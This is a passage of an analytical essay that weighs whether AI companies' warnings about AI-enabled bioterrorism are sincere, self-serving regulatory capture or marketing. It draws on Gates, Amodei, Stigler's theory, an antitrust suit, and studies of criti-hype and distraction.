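The warnings' long record is also relevant to their sincerity. Amodei notes that Anthropic took the same cautious line both when AI risk was a popular subject and after it became unpopular. His biological warning, like the older estimates from Hinton and Musk, came well before the 2026 elections and Anthropic's stock-market listing. The record doesn't rule out an older commercial motive, because a company could have repeated its warnings for three years either because it believed them or because it had found them useful from the start.

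### Bill Gates and the case for defence

On December 4, 2026, Bill Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the Congress that takes office in January. He calls the comparison of AI with the personal computer and the internet "totally misleading". He writes that AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks.

Gates is worried about human attackers gaining abilities that only major nations used to have and using AI to attack Americans "at an unprecedented scale", as Faisal (2026) reports in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*. In his annual letter in January, quoted by GeekWire, he had ranked the danger that a non-government group would design a biological weapon with open-source AI above that of a natural pandemic. His remark in September about "a billion deaths" also concerned AI in the wrong hands, according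 to Osmonbekov (2026) in *'A billion deaths'*.

*'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Gates's view that AI crossed danger thresholds in both biology and cybersecurity early in 2026. Amodei, who heads an AI company, was more cautious about biology and still wrote in June that biological risks "may soon follow". The two may mean different things, since a model can pass a threshold in a test before it puts anyone at much risk.

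Gates's agreement with Amodei is only partly independent evidence. As evidence of biological misuse, his letter cites a September report by Anthropic, Amodei's company, on five cases in which people used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons work. Treating the report and Gates's agreement as entirely separate evidence of the danger would therefore count the report twice.

Much of what Bill Gates proposes is defensive. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the seven steps he asks Congress to take. The last is to strengthen defences against biological and cyber attacks and build an early warning system that uses AI. He also wants one office to direct AI policy across the government, because it is often unclear who leads the defence against bioterrorism.

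Gates wants rules for AI companies as well as defences. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, reports that Gates would make companies share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. He would also ban releasing sufficiently powerful models in any form that lets users remove the safeguards, which would rule out open-weight releases. He endorsed Amodei's recent proposals and those of OpenAI's leaders, and called for cooperation with China on biological and cyber risks.

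AI may help doctors and health agencies as much as it helps attackers. It could speed up vaccine design and outbreak detection. Amodei wants these tools but expects only limited protection from them. He argues that a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people.

Arithmetic supports both men. If infections double every four days, 1,000 cases become 8,000 in twelve days and 64,000 in twenty-four. A warning system that detected the outbreak twelve days earlier would therefore let doctors start responding when there were an eighth as many cases. But a vaccine that took another six months to arrive would still come too late for most early victims, however quickly AI had designed it.

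Amodei's asymmetry is strongest for defences that begin after an attack. Cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment, both of which he recommends, can be in place beforehand. They would also work against natural epidemics and against attackers using a model that no company supervises, but they cost money every year whether or not anyone attacks.

### Acting before there is proof

Some members of Congress have already acted on the biological danger. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and customers. The bill would exempt products that are "clearly non-hazardous", according to Fortune (2026). Screening targets a physical step that an attacker might need regardless of what a chatbot had taught them, and it would also protect against attackers who use no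 AI. Amodei supports mandatory screening in addition to safeguards on models, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

Mark Warner, a Democrat, has complained that Congress waits for "a holy heck moment", and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for action before "a Chernobyl moment". Both were talking about AI in general, but their point applies especially to biology. Gates hopes that AI-related incidents such as cyberattacks will make the country "wake up". A country can usually survive a cyberattack and learn from it, but with a contagious weapon, the first clear proof of the danger might be a catastrophe.

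Amodei describes a related difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Legislators may write the wrong rules if they act early, but if they wait, even the right rules may no longer help.

Critics of precaution object that such reasoning could justify any restriction, since one can always imagine a disaster large enough. But a precaution is worth having only if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of an attack, multiplied by the share of that chance it removes and by the damage an attack would do. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. It is worth having if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.2%, so it can be justified without proof that an attack is coming. If attackers could easily switch to an unregulated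 model, so that the rule removed only 1% of the risk, the yearly chance would have to be above 10%.

Supporters of a rule therefore have to show both that the danger is serious and that the rule would work. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects the slogan that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because regulation can backfire and heavy rules provoke a backlash.

Legislators can act before an epidemic on evidence short of an attack, including laboratory trials and records of what people have tried to get models to do. Raj Panjabi, a physician, argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards are not enough, and he wants governments to agree on clear triggers for action before a crisis. Agreeing on triggers commits people in advance to what they will treat as serious evidence. Legislators could also agree on which results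 would justify relaxing the rules. Amodei writes that an honest search for evidence of danger must be able to turn up evidence that there is none.

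## The case that the alarm protects the leading AI companies

The rules Amodei asks for would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Critics who accuse him of regulatory capture reply that a leading company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more.

### How a rule can profit the companies it binds

The classic statement of this suspicion is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually want the regulation they get, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Industries want regulation, he argued, because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out newcomers or holding back substitutes. The American board that licensed airlines, for example, had not allowed a single new major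 carrier since its creation in 1938, and butter producers wanted the government to hold back margarine.

Stigler argued that the public puts up with this because the benefits go to a few and the costs are thinly spread. A producer who stands to gain millions will follow every hearing, while a customer who loses a few dollars a year will not. The theory doesn't require anyone to lie, and butter producers may have sincerely believed that margarine was bad for people.

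Later economists paid more attention to the cost of complying with rules. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models and report the results, which costs each developer $20 million a year regardless of its size. Suppose also that every developer made a profit of 20% of sales before the law.

| Developer | Yearly sales | Profit before the law | Compliance cost as a share of sales | Profit after the law |
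|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $50 billion | $10 billion | 0.04% | $9.98 billion |
| Medium | $600 million | $120 million | 3.3% | $100 million |
| Small | $40 million | $8 million | 50% | Loss of $12 million |

The small developer has to close or sell itself. The large one loses $20 million, but at the same profit margin, $100 million of new sales would recover that, and three small competitors that closed would leave behind customers who spend $120 million. So a large company could sensibly ask for a law that raises its own costs. The effect is stronger when more of the cost is fixed. If testing cost every developer 0.04% of its sales, nobody would close.

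Requiring approval before a model is released causes delay as well as expense. If a new model leads the market for six months before a competitor overtakes it, a three-month wait uses up half of that time. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a start-up whose only model is awaiting approval has nothing to sell.

People can run open-weight models without paying the developer, which limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for access to a closed model. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that restrictions on open models would in effect force commercial users to buy from a company such as Anthropic. He compares this to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market.

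Miller's example of a victim is a ten-person start-up that cannot staff a complicated compliance programme. Few companies of that size train frontier models, the kind Amodei wants outsiders to test. A firm that small is more likely to build its product on someone else's model, and would suffer mainly if free models disappeared. Amodei also supports export controls on AI chips, which Miller opposes because he says they led China to build up its own chip industry. If he is right, the controls were a mistake, but that has little to do with protecting Anthropic from start-ups.

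### Why biological weapons would make a good pretext

A company that wanted such rules would have reason to talk about biological weapons. Warnings about biased answers or harm to children invite lawsuits and restrictions against the largest companies, which have the most users. Warnings about engineered viruses don't put off many customers, since few need a chatbot's help with virology.

The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. A company that finds its model giving dangerous advice can't responsibly publish the advice, so the public has to trust the people who summarize it. Because the outcome is so frightening, even a small probability seems to justify a strict rule, and a senator who asks for proof risks looking careless about millions of deaths.

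The warning is most useful to a company with closed models as a direct argument against open ones. If a closed model fails a biological safety test, its developer can add safeguards and try again. The developer of an open-weight model can add safeguards too, but users can remove them after downloading the model. A rule that treats both kinds of model identically could therefore allow the closed one and forbid the open one.

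These features would make the warning useful to a company whether or not it was true, but a company with a real danger to report would also have to keep the same details secret. The secrecy is therefore almost no help in judging whether a company's warning is true. This makes tests by governments and independent scientists more valuable, because the testers can see the details and don't share the company's interest.

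### Different versions of the accusation

In August 2026, after leaving his post as Trump's adviser, David Sacks renewed his October 2025 accusation (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would leave models waiting in "long queues" for approval while China went ahead without such constraints. He also said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute widely, while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

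The investor Gavin Baker went further on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, saying people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Second-hand remarks are poor evidence of a plan, but Baker's story spread because many investors found it believable.

Senator John Cornyn worries that public alarm would produce rules favouring the leading firms, which could happen even if no company intended it. Representative Brad Knott, a former prosecutor, suspects the companies' motives. According to Prior, he compared them to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Apple asking for sweeping regulation of the whole technology sector once they were established.

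Ted Cruz says the government has a motive too. In *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, a statement the Senate Commerce Committee published, he describes companies placing former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks for the "responsible" use of the companies' products. He says the companies then applaud the new bureaucracy, and he expects much of the money to go to consultants and contractors.

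Some of the most respected critics are computer scientists who want AI research to stay open. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, and were spreading fear of human extinction to get laws that would cripple those models. That month Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI, which he thought would be the real catastrophe. LeCun again sided with Sacks and Baker in the dispute of August 2026, according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed.

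LeCun and Ng share Sacks's conclusion but not all of his reasons. Sacks worries about start-ups and the race with China. These two concerns can conflict, because Chinese developers now supply the best open-weight models, and keeping those models legal helps both American start-ups and the Chinese developers. The country an open-weight model comes from matters less to someone who mainly wants power over AI to be widely shared.

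Another version of the argument concerns who may use the most powerful models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, an opinion piece, warns of a "bifurcated" market in which officials and favoured corporations have the best models and everyone else is locked out. This version doesn't depend on fixed costs, because a small company that could afford every test might still not be on the list of approved customers.

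### The slowdown as a cartel

Wimbish and Dayen, writing from the left, argue that the companies may want relief from competing with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI spend enormous sums on each new model, and Wimbish and Dayen suggest that this spending, more than safety, could be why the companies want to slow down.

Such an agreement would let companies spend less on new models without losing customers to each other. Suppose two companies share $40 billion of yearly sales equally, and each can spend either $15 billion or $5 billion on its next model. If both spend heavily, each keeps $5 billion. If both hold back, each keeps $15 billion. But if only one holds back, most of its customers leave. Its sales fall to $5 billion and it keeps nothing, while its competitor sells $35 billion and keeps $20 billion. Each company therefore earns more by spending heavily, whatever the other does, so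 without an agreement each keeps $5 billion instead of $15 billion.

Amodei's safety argument for slowing down together has the same structure. The companies would gain from a joint slowdown whether their motive was safety or money, so wanting one doesn't show which motive they have. Customers would pay for worse models than competition would have given them.

Four subscribers have taken that complaint to court. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI under the main American antitrust law, based on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *新诉讼指控Anthropic、OpenAI等四巨头达成非法协议放缓AI开发* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on CBS News, adds that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed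 Amodei's essay the day he published it. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not privately decide that competition is too dangerous.

The court will have to decide whether there was an agreement, since public endorsements on the same day do not prove one. The lawsuit also does not depend on the danger being invented. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could escape human control and even destroy humanity if powerful companies set the safety rules in self-serving private deals.

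The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for a law that would hurt other firms. The companies can therefore legally seek protection through the government, as Stigler described, even though a private agreement among them might be illegal.

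Wimbish and Dayen see signs that the companies are preparing to use both routes. They cite a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an organisation to write their own standards. They also read Amodei's remark that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money. He could equally have meant a share of the profits or a say in decisions.

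The claim that the companies are short of cash fits Anthropic poorly. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, and that it had made an adjusted operating profit in its latest quarter. Adjusted profits leave out some costs, and a company that makes an adjusted profit can still need outside money for data centres. But investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, which suggests it could raise that money without a cartel.

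OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because of "everything happening with safety". If OpenAI badly needed cash, it would be giving up a large source of it, unless it expected the sale to go badly anyway.

A cartel also has to keep outsiders from catching up. In August Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of slowdown would restrain only the very best models and let developers who were behind keep advancing. The leaders would spend less for a while and then lose their lead, so this slowdown would suit a cartel poorly. It would suit one much better if other rules, such as limits on capable open-weight models, held the followers back.

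### What the companies answer

Amodei replied to Sacks within a week in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). SB 53, the California law that provoked the quarrel, exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them buy Anthropic's services. His co-founder Jack Clark said in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

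The exemption answers the fixed-cost argument well. In the example above, it would reduce the small developer's bill from $20 million to nothing. The medium developer would still pay 3.3% of its $600 million in sales, and a growing company might hesitate to grow past the exemption's limit. The exemption would not have surprised Stigler, who observed that small firms often do better in political decisions than one would expect from their market share, because they have votes and sympathy.

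Amodei's point about customers is weaker. Most start-ups that buy Claude don't train competing models, so Anthropic could value its customers and still want fewer competitors. Those customers also have a reason to want free models on the market, because being able to switch to one helps keep Claude's price down.

In August 2026, Amodei answered the charge more generally. He said it was a false choice between letting regulators concentrate AI in a few hands and distributing it freely. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports his view that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because models improve as developers spend more on building them. He argued that open-weight models shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips. He also said that Anthropic wanted frontier models to face stricter tests than weaker ones, which would favour challengers.

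If Amodei is right about concentration, blocking a regulator would not keep the market open, but a regulator could still make a concentrated market worse. He also supports a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves under government supervision. A regulator run by the industry will not reassure people who suspect capture, and much would depend on who sat on its board and whether small developers and outsiders had votes.

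Kahn answers Sacks by pointing to other regulated industries. San Francisco's restaurants have to follow food-safety and labour laws, and the city still has more than 3,000 of them. He grants that large chains find compliance easier, but thinks the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less useful for predicting what would happen to frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, so losing two or three would matter.

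The leading AI companies disagree about open-weight models. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking the government not to restrict them. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* connects the letter with reports that officials were considering limits on Chinese models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on selling access to closed models, but Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

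Two of the three leading companies signed a letter defending their free competitors, which they would be unlikely to do if the leading companies were using the bioweapon alarm together to protect themselves. But signing committed them to very little, and they may have wanted to please Nvidia or the White House. The letter is stronger evidence against a joint scheme than against the accusation aimed at Anthropic alone.

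Amodei responded three days later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports his admission that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, though he said "that has never been my goal". He said that a ban on American firms using Chinese models would do little for safety, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead wants safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. One reason he gave is that he thinks attackers have an advantage in biology.

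Amodei's position is narrower than a ban and would leave most open-weight models alone. But users could still strip the safeguards out of an open model, so if a capable one failed a biological test, its developer would have to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, lawyers at Mishcon de Reya found the company's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. They recommended regulating by capability and risk instead of by openness alone, which is close to what Amodei says he wants.

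Anthropic's defenders can also point out that its views have hurt it in Washington. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes official frustration with the company that had been building for months before Sacks's post. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the Defense Department at the time, worth up to $200 million. A company that wanted favours from the government would normally avoid a public quarrel with it. But Congress and the states also write rules, and a company might accept a few years of bad relations with one administration to get laws that would outlast it.

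Alarm can also lead to restrictions that a company did not choose. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which threatened sales abroad. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the administration's responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard". Regulatory capture is profitable when a company can predict and shape the rules, so telling an unpredictable government that its own product may be dangerous is a riskier way for a company to make money.

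### What the critics have to gain

Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that Sacks and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, say they have sold large parts of their investments in AI and cryptocurrency. But in July 2025, while he was advising the president, Craft led a $22 million investment in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Vultron's announcement mentioned his White House role. Investors in AI start-ups gain if those companies avoid regulation and have free models to build on.

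Nvidia also gains, because it sells chips to everyone who runs a model and does better with thousands of developers than with three or four large ones that can bargain over prices or design their own chips. *Fear is not a policy framework* (2026), from the Texas Association of Business, argues that large incumbents can absorb regulatory costs that small competitors cannot. The association speaks for employers who generally prefer fewer rules. Meta was giving away its open-weight models when LeCun, its chief AI scientist, attacked the closed companies in 2023.

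These interests justify the same scepticism as Anthropic's, but they affect some of the critics' claims more than others. Anyone can check the arithmetic of fixed costs without trusting Sacks, while his claim to know why Amodei gives warnings depends much more on his judgement and candour.

Ng has competing interests. He runs a fund that builds and invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from light regulation. In 2024, after accusing large companies of spreading fear, he joined the board of Amazon, one of the largest investors in Anthropic.

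## The case that the alarm is advertising and a distraction

Many academics and campaigners distrust the companies' warnings for a different reason, and they want more regulation of AI. They mostly study harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, housing discrimination and deepfake pornography. They say that talk of catastrophe advertises the product, distracts from those harms, and makes the companies look like the only people who can keep AI safe.

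Two months before the 2023 extinction statement, when Elon Musk and others asked for a pause in AI development, the Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) argued that the start-ups selling AI wanted people to fear it. After the statement, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the magazine Undark that companies find it much cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to fix biased software or make up for lost jobs. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he added, because a business that hears how powerful AI is will fear being left behind without it. Calo knows many of the people who signed and thinks most of them are sincere, so he accuses them of exaggerating and of gaining from it, but not of lying.

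### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes the definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". If an advertising company boasts that its software can control what people buy, a critic who warns of mass mind control has accepted the boast without checking it. The critic gets an audience in return, while the company gets a free endorsement. Vinsel discussed how this applies to AI in an interview for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

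Other writers have since stretched the word to cover the companies' own warnings. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for a British campaign group, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. Richard Seymour uses it in much the same way in *Jacobin*, although he does not doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say.

Vinsel's original meaning is more useful for judging warnings about biological weapons, because it suggests asking whether the person giving the warning has checked the company's claims. A senator who repeats Anthropic's estimate that models may double or triple an attacker's chance of success is trusting a company that sells them, while a scientist who runs a laboratory trial is checking the claim, whatever the result.

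Companies have sometimes made a model sound more independent than it was. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. In the card for GPT-4, OpenAI told a frightening story about the model but left out the prompts and other help people had given it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others repeated the story. System cards resemble the side-effect warnings that drug companies have to give, but they are voluntary, and the article suggests they may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

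Some critics of the industry think this argument doesn't go far enough. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer call it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss doom talk as advertising while people are already losing their jobs to AI.

### Does fear sell AI?

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement. He jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. But when he studied more than seventy AI commercials, he found themes of empowerment and efficiency. They show AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If fear persuaded ordinary customers, some commercials would probably use it.

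Experiments with consumers also suggest that fear puts buyers off. In Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), participants read descriptions of a television that were identical except that one group's included the words "artificial intelligence". Across a range of products, people were less willing to buy when the description mentioned AI, which the researchers put down to lower emotional trust. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* reports that presenting AI as better than people can make it seem a threat to humanity, and describes a message designed to calm that fear. Neither team tested warnings about weapons, and a company choosing software may react differently from a person choosing a television.

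The marketing argument is more plausible if the intended audience is investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay a "pitch deck" and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after he published it. The timing proves little, because investors usually take longer than seventeen days to agree on a deal of that size. Anthropic's sales were also growing very fast, which would attract investors anyway. Nvidia's value has soared during the AI boom too, even though its head, Jensen Huang, complains of alarmism.

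Still, a warning could raise a company's value under some conditions. Suppose an investor thinks a share will be worth $1,000 if AI transforms the economy and $100 if it doesn't, and gives the transformation a 10% chance. The share is worth $190 to that investor. After hearing a warning, the investor raises that chance to 20%, but also comes to believe that the transformation would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and making the share worthless. The share is now worth (0.8 × $100) + (0.2 × 0.9 × $1,000), or $260. The warning would lower the share's value only if the investor put the chance that the transformation would be fatal above 45%.

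In this example, the investor pays more because AI seems more powerful, while the danger reduces the gain. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which a 1% chance that AI abruptly transforms the economy roughly doubles the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares compared with that of other shares. Adding a risk of extinction narrows that gap. A company that only wanted to impress investors would therefore do better to talk about AI's power and leave out extinction.

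Warnings about biological weapons are even poorer advertising. A bank told that a model can find holes in its software has a reason to buy access before criminals do. But few customers can protect themselves from a virus by subscribing to a chatbot, and a model that helps a terrorist could bring its developer lawsuits and new restrictions.

There is little direct evidence from the stock market. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered, then tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind of news earned different returns. Returns differed for news classed as misinformation, though news in that category peaked mostly with developments in AI policy. They did not differ reliably for news about malicious use. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in those years, so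 the study can't show how their own warnings affected their value.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document it must give investors before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and states that misuse in biology could do even more harm than AI-assisted cyberattacks (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

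Critics can read Anthropic's prospectus as a sales pitch. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. But the law requires companies to disclose risks, and shareholders are far more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it exaggerated. A long list of dangers may therefore reflect legal caution, so it is weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity.

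### Industries that denied the danger

Companies with dangerous products usually play the danger down. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls how American cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953. Scientists had found evidence that smoking was harmful, and the executives feared regulation. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and kept asking for it. Kayser-Bril writes that all industries followed. The best-known later case is the oil companies' campaign to cast doubt on climate science. He adds that the nuclear power industry always minimised either the chance of an accident or its size.

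AI executives instead emphasise a catastrophe that has not happened. Kayser-Bril regards this as a new way of avoiding regulation. But a company that volunteers a danger others would hide arguably deserves some belief, and it deserves more if the admission could harm it. Evidence about smoking threatened cigarette makers with lawsuits and lost customers, whereas nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. A warning about biological weapons is riskier for the company, because the victims of an attack could use it to show that the company knew of the danger.

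Technology companies still use the tobacco method for harms that are already measurable. According to Kayser-Bril, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Google fits his account well because it owns YouTube and its AI chief has signed warnings of catastrophe. Anthropic, which warns more than its competitors, had no part in that case.

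Kayser-Bril's evidence of a deliberate strategy is thin. He observes that none of the executives who called for a pause in 2023 kept to one, but a company might refuse to pause alone for fear of its competitors. He also says that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules, to stop a high-speed railway in California. The state began building the railway two years later.

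### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI companies use "pseudoscientific" research and "fearmongering terminology" to distract regulators with imaginary scenarios. Their example is the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Joe Biden in 2023, which they call toothless.

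Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Gebru sees extinction talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Her institute wants rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. One of its engineers told Popular Science that the 2023 statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation that published the statement, replied that it would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms.

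Bender and Hanna also argued that language models cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers. If that were right, a chatbot could hardly help anyone make a weapon. But the claim now looks much less plausible, and Ortutay describes AI systems that solve problems beyond human capacity. Bender and Hanna's case about present harms doesn't depend on that claim, since a capable system can still discriminate or help someone make deepfakes.

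The philosopher Shannon Vallor accepts that AI poses an existential risk, "but not the one you think", according to the headline of Vox's *Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk* (2024). In an interview with Nautilus, she was sceptical of treating chatbots as an unfamiliar kind of mind, and her interviewer agreed that apocalyptic claims got far too much airtime. The threat from people misusing AI does not depend on whether chatbots have minds.

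*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

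| Rating | Effect of existential-risk headlines, February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

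With dozens of hypotheses, some results will look significant by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

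Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of coverage. People can also raise all their ratings at once, but a legislature has limited time to divide among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding and regulators' attention.

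Other studies suggest that the public has stayed focused on nearer dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Americans' main fear about AI in August 2026 was still that it would replace workers, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*.

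The evidence that the warnings distract governments is mixed. Kayser-Bril says that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later. This sequence fits the distraction argument but does not show that the warning changed her mind. In the United States, Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as biological weapons.

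Calo rightly argues that money and attention are finite, so a new priority must displace something, but the displaced work may have nothing to do with AI. Officials who check orders for synthetic DNA seldom investigate housing discrimination. A general debate about superintelligence is more likely to compete with work on present harms, because the same technology committees handle both.

Some supporters of the distraction argument take nuclear danger seriously. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls for attention to present problems, including military misuse of AI, and warns that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could behave unexpectedly. According to the article, a flawed system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one.

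### The only people able to manage it

A company that calls its technology uniquely dangerous can claim that only it is qualified to control it. The New Republic calls the message "we are the responsible ones" both a moral claim and a barrier against competitors. In Jacobin, Seymour describes the reasoning as a justification for building AI, on the grounds that worse people will build it if conscientious people don't.

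This described the companies better in 2023, when they were offering voluntary promises. Amodei now asks for binding rules and outside testing, which would be an odd request if he wanted the public to think that only his company can manage the danger. But outsiders would still depend on the companies for access to the models, and perhaps for trained staff, so the companies could keep much of their influence.

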